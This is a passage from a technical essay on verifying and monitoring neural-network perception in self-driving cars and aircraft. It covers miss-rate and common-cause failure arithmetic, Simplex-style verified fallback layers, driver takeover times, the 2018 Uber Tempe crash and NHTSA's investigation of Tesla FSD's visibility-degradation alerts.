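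Confidence estimates can make such a model more useful. In DeepDECS, a related method by Calinescu and colleagues, engineers apply verification checks to individual outputs, such as whether the network is locally robust at that image. They count errors separately for outputs that pass and outputs that fail, then search for a controller that treats the two groups differently. For instance, if 1% of passing outputs and 30% of failing outputs are wrong, the aircraft can slow down whenever an output fails. These separate error rates are calibration measurements, and like other calibration measurements, they go out of date when conditions change.

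Researchers can also keep the network in the proof and replace only the camera. One VNN-COMP test set joins a taxiing controller to a second network that generates taxiway images. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 properties, 59 of which held. Engineers can state these properties in terms of position and heading, which solves much of the specification problem. But the proof then depends on how well the generator imitates the camera. For example, the proof doesn't cover a wet taxiway that reflects the sky if the generator never produces one.

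### A verified layer beside an unverified network

The third approach accepts that nobody can verify the main network and adds a simpler system that somebody can. In Perception Simplex, an earlier design by Bansal and colleagues, a conventional algorithm groups the points from a laser scanner into obstacles. It doesn't identify them. Geometry guarantees that it detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

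y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. If the network misses an obstacle that this layer has detected in the car's way, the layer brakes.

The formula also limits how fast the car can safely drive. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the layer is certain to detect a child one metre tall from 80 metres away. A car that reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 100 km/h. An obstacle half a metre tall is certain to be detected only from 30 metres, which lowers the safe speed to about 58 km/h. A certifier can check every step of this argument without examining the network's internals.

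Perception Simplex cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked in the next one. Synergistic Simplex lets the verified layer use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer from using unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that this exception preserves the original guarantee if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. The verified layer may not use a step that obstacle detection relies on, such as shared image preprocessing, because one fault there could disable both.

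They tested the design in a driving simulator by making the network miss a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each combination:

| System | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In a separate simulation, the verified layer also sent the obstacle's position back to the planner so that it could find another route. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping.

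The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, that obstacles don't move towards the car, and that the lane estimate is correct. The earlier design also made the first two assumptions, so neither design's guarantee covers a child running into the road. The new design gets its lane estimate from a learned network, so the estimate's reliability has to be judged from test data. If the estimate is off by one lane, the verified layer may treat an obstacle straight ahead as if it were in the next lane and only release the throttle.

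Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with a wrong lane estimate is in danger anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic, and that neither design guaranteed safety in that case. They are right about the formal guarantee, but when both lane detection and obstacle detection fail, Perception Simplex still brakes for the obstacle and Synergistic Simplex may not. Their formulas give the chance of unsafe behaviour after a double failure as 50% with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex, and 75% with the network alone, if every fault has a 50% chance of spreading to the next component.

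How much this matters depends on how often both outputs fail together. In the simulator, a single network produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data. The theorem requires only that neither output feeds into the other, which is true here, but a common cause could still corrupt both. If each output fails in 1% of scenes and the failures are independent, both fail in one scene in 10,000. If low sun causes half of each output's failures and always affects both, both fail in at least one scene in 200.

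If the lane estimate came with a confidence score, the verified layer could go back to braking for every nearby obstacle, as Perception Simplex does, when the score is low. The proof would then hold unless the lane estimate is wrong and its score is high, and someone has to measure how often that happens on real roads.

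## How much a failure warning lowers the risk

A wrong lane estimate with a high confidence score is an unwarned failure, because nothing triggers the fallback. The rate of such failures is

λ · m,

where λ is the number of dangerous failures of the perception component per hour and m is the monitor's miss rate. Suppose the component fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 5% of those failures. The result is 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, or five unwarned failures in a million hours. The monitor has reduced the rate twentyfold, provided that the fallback makes every warned failure harmless.

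Whether a twentyfold reduction is enough depends on the target. The EU's indicative figure for fully automated vehicles is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so if every unwarned failure killed someone, the miss rate would have to be one in 1,000. The target for the most critical aircraft functions is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which requires a miss rate of one in 100,000. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains where the aircraft target comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then each condition can occur at a rate of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour if the fleet is to avoid them all over its lifetime. SMIRK's monitor misses 7% of failures on the more generous count, and its miss rate would have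 to be 7,000 times lower to meet the aircraft target.

Improving the detector can lower λ but raise m, so it isn't always equivalent to improving the monitor, as the formula might suggest. In a million hours, the component in the example fails 100 times and the monitor catches 95 of those failures. Suppose engineers retrain the detector and eliminate 80 failures, all of them obvious ones that the monitor caught. The detector now fails 20 times and the monitor still misses five, so the miss rate rises from 5% to 25% and the rate of unwarned failures stays the same. A developer who multiplied the new failure rate by the old miss rate would claim one unwarned failure in a million hours instead of five.

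### Failures that also blind the monitor

Some causes defeat the component and the monitor together. If a share c of all failures has such a cause, and the monitor misses a share m of the others, the rate of unwarned failures is

λ · [c + (1 − c) · m].

With one failure in 10,000 hours and c = 1%, the term λ · c alone comes to one in a million hours, and no improvement in m can bring the total below that:

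| Miss rate for other failures | Unwarned failures per billion hours, no shared causes | With 1% shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 5,950 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,099 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 1,001 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

At a miss rate of 5%, the shared causes add less than a fifth to the total, so testers could easily overlook them. At 0.001%, they account for nearly all of it, and a monitor that would otherwise have met the aviation target falls short of it by a factor of a thousand.

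A monitor that shares a sensor, training data or internal features with the component is especially likely to fail for the same reason as the component. If low sun washes a pedestrian out of the image, a monitor that uses the same image can't detect her either, although it may still react to the glare and so isn't worthless. If annotators overlooked people in dark coats beside dark hedges, the detector learns to ignore them, and a monitor trained on the same labels learns to treat that as correct. If the network's features are nearly the same for a man lying in the road and a patch of new tarmac, a monitor that uses those features can't tell them apart.

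Building the monitor separately helps less than one might expect. Software engineers have long had separate teams write two versions of a program in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that in experiments this improved reliability, but by much less than independent failures would have. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, and in those scenes the detector and a separately built check each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, while in all other scenes neither fails. Each then fails in one scene in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million scenes. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. An assessor can't calculate the joint failure rate from the two average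 failure rates alone.

Experience in service is more encouraging. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus aircraft with diverse flight-control software have flown a very large number of hours, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that use diverse software. But this record does not show how much the diversity contributed, or how much it would contribute in a different system.

An independent sensor helps because it tends to fail in different scenes from a camera. Radar doesn't use visible light, for example, so low sun doesn't affect it. If a radar check caught 99% of the detector failures that the camera-based monitor misses, the floor in the example would drop from one in a million hours to one in 100 million. That would meet the figure for cars but would still be ten times the aviation target.

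Even separate sensors share causes of failure. Heavy rain can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, and the two may share a power supply, a clock or the software that combines their data. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack readings. That software had no diverse backup. They take the accident as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

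### The monitor doesn't shorten the test

The 300 failures needed to show a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence follow a general rule. For a miss rate of m, testers need about 3/m independent failures without a single miss. If they wait for failures to occur in ordinary operation, each one takes 1/λ hours on average, so the whole test takes

(3/m) · (1/λ) = 3/(λm) hours.

Now suppose the testers ignore the monitor's miss rate and simply try to show that unwarned failures occur at a rate of no more than λm. By the same rule, they need 3/(λm) hours without one. The two tests take equally long:

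| Target for unwarned failures | Miss rate needed if λ = 10⁻⁴ | Failures needed | Hours of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 5% | 60 | 600,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 0.001% | 300,000 | 3 billion |

A thousand test cars driving day and night would need about three and a half years to log 30 million hours and about 340 years to log three billion.

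Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about software in general. Requirements of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted their analysis, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, later recalled. They imagine an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

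t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in a million of running another billion. The observer must first see a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of a billion more. An observer who starts with a strong belief in the program can reach the same confidence sooner, but then very little of that confidence comes from the test.

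They also asked whether other evidence could justify such a belief. A good record with the same development method helps only a little. If all n earlier projects succeeded, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early and those that rarely cause failures remain. In one command-and-control system, the total running time in testing was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure at the 40th failure and 70 times at the 130th. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but in their judgement not enough to reach 10⁻⁹.

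Fleets accumulate hours much faster today than in 1993, but the arithmetic is the same. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its highest integrity level, but another part notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Provoked and simulated failures

Testers can avoid the wait by causing failures themselves. They can smear the lens, dim the headlamps, add fog to recorded images or generate difficult scenes in a simulator. The calculation then no longer includes the factor 1/λ. If one simulated scene in 100 makes the detector fail, collecting 300,000 failures takes 30 million scenes, a large but feasible computing job.

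However, a miss rate is an average over a particular mix of failures. Suppose testers provoke failures with fog (60% of the total), glare (30%) and a dirty lens (10%), and the monitor misses 0.1%, 0.2% and 1% of them respectively. The overall miss rate is 0.22%. Now suppose 5% of failures on real roads have a cause that nobody thought of simulating, such as a person wrapped in a blanket, and the monitor misses half of these. The miss rate on real roads is then about 2.7%, roughly twelve times the measured one.

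Recorded failures from real roads provide only a weak check on the simulation. If a developer has 60 recorded failures and the monitor's true miss rate is 2.7%, there is still about a one-in-five chance that the monitor catches all 60.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Littlewood and Rushby are more optimistic about modest targets. They consider statistical testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000 demands, if testers select cases with exactly the probabilities that occur in operation and can reliably judge each result. Judging results is easy in a simulator, which has the true position of every pedestrian, but selecting cases with the probabilities that occur on a city street is much harder.

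Mechanical engineers can also test a part under a much heavier load than it will bear in use. If the part survives, they can be confident about lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually lacks any such measure of stress, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of one thing. The same seems to be true of perception monitors. In the runway experiment, the unfamiliarity monitor caught nearly all errors in strong fog but few under medium frosted blur, so passing a severe test didn't guarantee passing a milder one.

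Littlewood and Strigini describe a way to quantify this doubt, in which engineers estimate the probability that an assumption holds and count the system as failing whenever it doesn't. Here the assumption would be that a real failure belongs to one of the simulated kinds. If that is true of 99% of failures, the remaining 1% enter the formula like shared causes, and the floor is again one unwarned failure in a million hours. Provoked failures are therefore good evidence for a claim of one in 100, and possibly one in 1,000, but I don't see how they could support one in 100,000 for a camera on public roads.

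### A channel that is "possibly perfect"

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is legitimate. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, and an assessor might believe that its design has no faults.

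Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a given demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B is either perfect or not, whatever today's demand happens to be. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A therefore gives no information about whether B is perfect.
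4. The probability that the system fails on a demand is then at most p_A × p_B.

The third step would be wrong for two ordinary channels, because a failure of A would suggest that the demand was hard, and B would then be more likely to fail too.

This result requires a very demanding claim about B. "Perfect" means that B never violates the safety property that matters. A proof raises the assessor's confidence that B is perfect but doesn't settle it, because it shows only that the program matches its specification, which may be wrong. The assessor also has to ask whether the proof covers only an abstract design or also the code that runs, the sensors and the surroundings, and whether the proof tools are sound. If B fails even once in the final tests, the claim is false and the developer has to replace the whole channel. Given these demands, Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one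 in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for p_B.

They then add a term C for causes common to both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) · p_A · p_B.

With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If p_A and p_B both fall to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the bound is still about 10⁻⁵ because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends never claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, so C limits what can be claimed for the whole system.

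Littlewood and Rushby also describe a way to avoid including every doubt in C: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is too, she can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The calculation puts no bound on the probability of failure in the other 15%. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* shows how to update a cautious estimate for two channels after a run of demands without a failure.

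The argument about perfection does not lower the risk bound for a learned monitor. Testers have seen SMIRK's autoencoder accept false detections, so p_B is 1 and the bound is p_A. The argument suits the geometric check in Perception Simplex much better, but the check's guarantee excludes obstacles that move towards the car. If these obstacles account for 30% of the network's dangerous failures, c in the earlier formula could be as high as 0.3. A network that fails once in 10,000 hours could then still produce 30 unwarned failures in a million hours.

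The choice of which property to monitor matters as much as the proof. Littlewood and Rushby advise against monitoring a component's detailed requirements, because critical software usually meets those and the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves. They recommend monitoring properties closer to the safety of the whole system. For a car, that suggests checking whether the path ahead is clear.

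### What false alarms cost

Suppose that the component fails in one frame in 10,000, and that the monitor catches 95% of these failures and warns on 1% of correct frames. In a million frames:

| | Frames | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Component wrong | 100 | 95 |
| Component right | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 warnings (0.94%) are true. At ten frames a second, a million frames take about 28 hours, so the car would produce a warning every ten seconds on average.

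Catching every failure would raise the share of true warnings only to 0.99%. For half of them to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one correct frame in 100 to about one in 10,500. A better detector lowers the share of true warnings. If it fails in only one frame in 100,000, fewer than one warning in 1,000 is true, even though the monitor is as good as before. Engineers can remove isolated false alarms by requiring several warnings in a row before the car reacts, but this does little when a wet lens triggers the monitor for minutes.

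False alarms also carry a risk of their own, and Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat them as a separate kind of failure and add up the harm from both. In the notation used here, the risk per hour is roughly

λ · m + F · s,

where F is the number of unnecessary fallbacks per hour and s is the probability that one of them does as much harm as an unwarned failure. With λ = 10⁻⁴ and m = 5%, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the car brakes hard for no reason once in 100 hours, and one such stop in 1,000 causes a serious crash, the second term is 10⁻⁵. The monitor then lowers the total risk from 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of less than seven instead of twenty. If one stop in 100 causes a crash, the car is slightly more dangerous with the monitor than without it.

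Designers who try to suppress false alarms can also suppress true ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft automatically used whichever appeared healthier. The selected computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels independently and generated a low-fuel warning, but the flight warning computer was designed to suppress that warning unless both control computers had failed.

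The independent device that measured the fuel had worked, but a rule kept it from triggering the warning. Littlewood and Rushby think the rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms, since the control computers had better data on fuel levels. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the independent device should always be able to trigger the warning. The miss rate that matters to a certifier is therefore that of the whole chain up to the fallback.

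### Updating the safety case in operation

The values of λ, m and c in a safety case come from tests before release, and they may be wrong or go out of date. Several groups have therefore proposed updating the safety case with data from operation. Two of the proposals use subjective logic, a method for calculating with opinions that have three parts: belief in a claim, disbelief and uncertainty. The parts add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are usually

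belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With little evidence most of the opinion is uncertainty, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates.

*CUBICS* divides the ODD into situations, such as fog at dusk, and keeps a separate opinion about the component for each. When the situation is uncertain, the system splits the evidence among the possible situations. If there is an 80% chance that an error occurred in rain and a 20% chance that it occurred in dry weather, the error counts as 0.8 of a failure for rain and 0.2 for dry weather. An overall figure then weights each situation by how often it occurs.

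In a synthetic test with eight situations and 5,000 cycles, the method recovered the failure rates that the researchers had built in. They then applied it to a YOLOv12 detector and labelled images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The detector found 65% of labelled people both overall and in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The uncertainty was 0.083 for the fog group, compared with 0.0001 for all the images together. An engineer can therefore see that the fog result is both bad and poorly supported, which the pooled figure doesn't show.

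The method assumes that the failure rate within each situation is constant, that detections are interchangeable and correctly labelled, and that the list of situations is complete. A missed pedestrian ten metres away counts the same as one barely visible in the distance. Old evidence keeps its full weight, even if the component's performance has since changed. Mistakes about the weather matter most where data are scarce. When the researchers deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved noticeably.

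*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) attaches a safety performance indicator to a claim in the safety case. The example is a detector of traffic cones at roadworks, which found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.66%) in tests before deployment. In operation, the system examines ten frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Frames without a violation gradually raise belief in the claim. A violation immediately turns some belief into disbelief. The designers made this shift larger than ordinary statistics would justify because they want a prompt reaction.

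In the CARLA driving simulator, belief fell when the detector missed partly hidden cones, then recovered slowly. It rose during a drive without violations. After a short night drive, considerable uncertainty remained. The method assumes that successive groups of ten frames are independent, which is doubtful when the same cones stay in view, and it used the simulator's record of where the cones were. Because of the extra penalty, a certifier can't treat the resulting belief as a success probability and multiply it into a risk calculation. The threshold would also let a detector miss one cone in three in every frame without ever committing a violation, so belief in the claim would keep rising even though the detector fell far short of 95.66%.

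*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from the causes of an accident. Its example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians. Engineers draw a fault tree, which traces a collision back to events such as a missed detection and then to conditions such as fog, poor light or speed. They convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. The network also includes how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how adequate the tests were, and the detector's own uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout. As the car drives, sensors supply the current conditions and the network updates the confidence in the detector.

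This is a proof of concept, and its confidence figures depend on the accuracy of tables that experts fill in at first and refine with data later. When two events must both occur, the method multiplies their probabilities, which is correct only if the events are independent once the listed causes are taken into account. The network can include a shared cause of two failures, such as fog, only if the hazard analysis identified it. Refining the limits automatically from simulation data can also produce conflicting rules. In the published example, one learned rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another, with the same limits on light and fog, puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it unless the rain is very heavy.

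All of these methods depend on knowing when the component was wrong, and a car in traffic can learn this only from its monitor. At the per-frame rates used above, counting every warning as a failure would give a failure rate of about 1% of frames, a hundred times the true rate. Engineers can review the warnings and discard the false ones, but every failure without a warning would still count as a success. If fog causes failures that the monitor misses, confidence in the detector's performance in fog will rise with every foggy hour the car drives.

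## Whether a warning comes in time: driver alerts and automatic fallback

The formula λ · m for unwarned failures counts every warning as a success, even one that sounds a tenth of a second before impact, too late for a driver to act. A certifier therefore needs to know how much time a warning leaves, as well as how often it comes.

### The time budget

Suppose a car with driver assistance enters a fog bank on a motorway, and a broken-down van is standing in its lane. Several things have to happen before the car reaches the van:

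1. The system recognises that fog has degraded the camera image.
2. It decides to alert the driver, and the alert appears or sounds.
3. The driver looks up, works out what is wrong and takes control.
4. The car brakes or steers until it is out of danger.

If the first three steps take t₁, t₂ and t₃ seconds, the car travels at speed v, and the driver brakes with deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

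d = v · (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v² / (2a).

At 110 km/h, a car travels 31 metres each second. If recognition and the alert together take one second, the driver takes 2.72 seconds to respond, and the car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 190 metres to stop. If fog limits the view to 100 metres and recognition begins only when the van comes into view, the car can stop in time from at most 68 km/h. With automatic braking after the same first second, it could stop in time from 105 km/h.

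A warning about visibility, though, can come before the system detects the van. If it comes as the car enters the fog, 300 metres before the van, even the driver at 110 km/h has room to stop. This earlier warning is the main advantage of monitoring visibility as well as obstacles, and a slow monitor loses that advantage.

### How long drivers take

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations that their steering assistance couldn't handle. One car asked the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it drifted out of its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The paper compares these times with an average driver reaction time of 2.72 seconds, taken from earlier research. A driver who waited for the request and took that long to react would have taken control more than two seconds after the car left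 its lane.

In the simulator experiment *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people drove 18 scenarios that varied the visibility, the gap to the car ahead and that car's acceleration. They took 3.12 seconds on average to react (standard deviation 0.62 seconds), and none of the three factors had a significant effect on this time. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a small effect, but it gives designers no reason to expect faster reactions in fog.

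These numbers can be combined with a monitor's miss rate. If a share L of warnings comes too late, the effective miss rate is

m + (1 − m) · L.

Suppose the component fails 100 times in a million hours and the monitor warns of 95 of those failures. If takeover times follow a bell curve with the mean and spread from the simulator, the results are:

| Time the alert leaves for taking control | Drivers who are too late | Failures without a usable warning |
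|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 96% | 97 |
| 3 s | 58% | 60 |
| 4 s | 8% | 12 |
| 5 s | 0.1% | 5 |

With three seconds available, cutting the monitor's miss rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the last figure only from 60 to 58. Giving the alert one second earlier would reduce it to 12.

The last row is probably too optimistic. People in a simulator expect something to happen, while drivers on the road may be looking at a phone. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* reports that doing other tasks generally lengthens takeover time. Takeover time also leaves out the time needed to avoid the obstacle, because the usual definition, which *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* adopts, ends it when manual driving starts. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, Li, Xuan and Li (2023) therefore divided the process into reaction,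 control and recovery when they tested 40 drivers with either three or five seconds' warning.

A driver can react quickly to a warning but still react badly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. Shi and colleagues found that drivers reacted best overall with six seconds. Tan and Zhang found that drivers understood the situation around them best with 16 to 30 seconds. These results conflict less than they seem to because the researchers measured different things, but *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* notes that the best lead time is still in dispute.

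### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and Uber relied on an operator behind the wheel to intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

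The car's sensors picked Herzberg up in good time. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification between vehicle, pedestrian and "other". *Blind Spot*, another summary of the case, explains that each change reset the tracking, so the system didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

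| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects her, and its classification starts to change |
| 1.5 s | She is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around a stationary object |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises an imminent collision, at 40 mph (64 km/h) |
| About 0.2 s | The system alerts the operator |

At that speed, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.5 seconds without braking. Adding 2.72 seconds for the operator's reaction gives 4.2 seconds, so an alert within 1.4 seconds of the first detection might have been early enough. The system didn't need to identify her to issue that alert. A classification that keeps changing is itself a sign of uncertainty, and a monitor could have used it to trigger a warning.

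Even 1.2 seconds before impact, immediate automatic braking at 6 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But according to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically, and the car only slowed gradually. The developers had solved a false-alarm problem by leaving emergencies to a person, who then had almost no time to react. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports the NTSB's finding that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

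Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. An earlier alert might not have been enough for someone that distracted. Uber told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This would be the right kind of improvement, because the car would brake early and without waiting for a human.

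### Tesla's degradation detector

The best-documented dispute about late warnings in cars on sale concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise at all times. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying only on cameras. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

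US manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA investigates possible defects afterwards. On 17 October 2024, it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. It describes the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

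On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, having identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which closed the first stage, describes the problem more narrowly, as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, so the alleged defect is now in the monitor rather than the driving software as a whole. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and the agency will also examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

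NHTSA reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The perception component and its monitor thus failed together, as expected when both depend on the same cameras.

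From these crashes, NHTSA concludes only that the data "raise concerns" about the system as first deployed and as later updated. It has not determined that the cars have a defect. Crash reports also leave out failures that ended harmlessly, so these nine crashes can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

According to NHTSA, a fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, Tesla submitted its report in late June 2024, and it started developing an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. The update would apparently not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which cars.

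Tesla also told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

### The July 2026 request

On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for almost every quantity in the time budget. For each kind of reduced visibility that the system recognises and responds to by disengaging, Tesla has to provide the time:

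- from when the fog, dust or glare first comes into view to when the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection to any alert
- from the alert to disengagement

Tesla must also describe any braking or steering at disengagement, and list the conditions that the system cannot recognise. The list may be the hardest item to provide, because engineers can list the failures they have found but may have missed others, particularly if crash data are incomplete.

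NHTSA asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert. For two updates, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it also asks for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, and how many training, validation and test examples showed fog, glare or dust. These counts would give the monitor's miss and false alarm rates for degraded images. But a degraded image isn't the same as a perception failure, since FSD may cope with light fog or miss a van in clear weather. The counts also don't include times, so a late detection may look like a success unless someone combines the counts with the delays.

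The agency also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking. It requests the resulting trade-offs, including any change in the number of real problems missed. Both error rates are needed to tell whether a drop in false alarms came from a better monitor or only from a higher threshold.

### A yellow alert without a chime

A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and describe any studies of its effect on safety and on drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. The agency has not found that the change slowed drivers' reactions.

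Removing the chime might slow the driver's response. A driver who is looking at the road or has closed her eyes can hear a chime but won't see a yellow message on a screen. If the missing sound delays her by one second, the car travels another 31 metres at 110 km/h. But Tesla may have had good reason to soften the alert if most of its warnings were false, because drivers learn to ignore false alarms. To settle this, someone would have to measure how quickly drivers respond to each version after weeks of ordinary use, including the false alarms.

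NHTSA also asks whether drivers can dismiss an alert, and how long before each crash the last one appeared. The agency notes in its letter that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. That would be a failure of communication as well as detection, so the agency asks Tesla to assess 15 public statements. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this may take longer to act on a warning about fog.

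Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. This implies that the driver should notice fog without an alert. But a camera may lose its view while the driver can still see the road, for example when low sun shines directly into the lens. She then cannot tell by looking outside that the system has stopped working properly.

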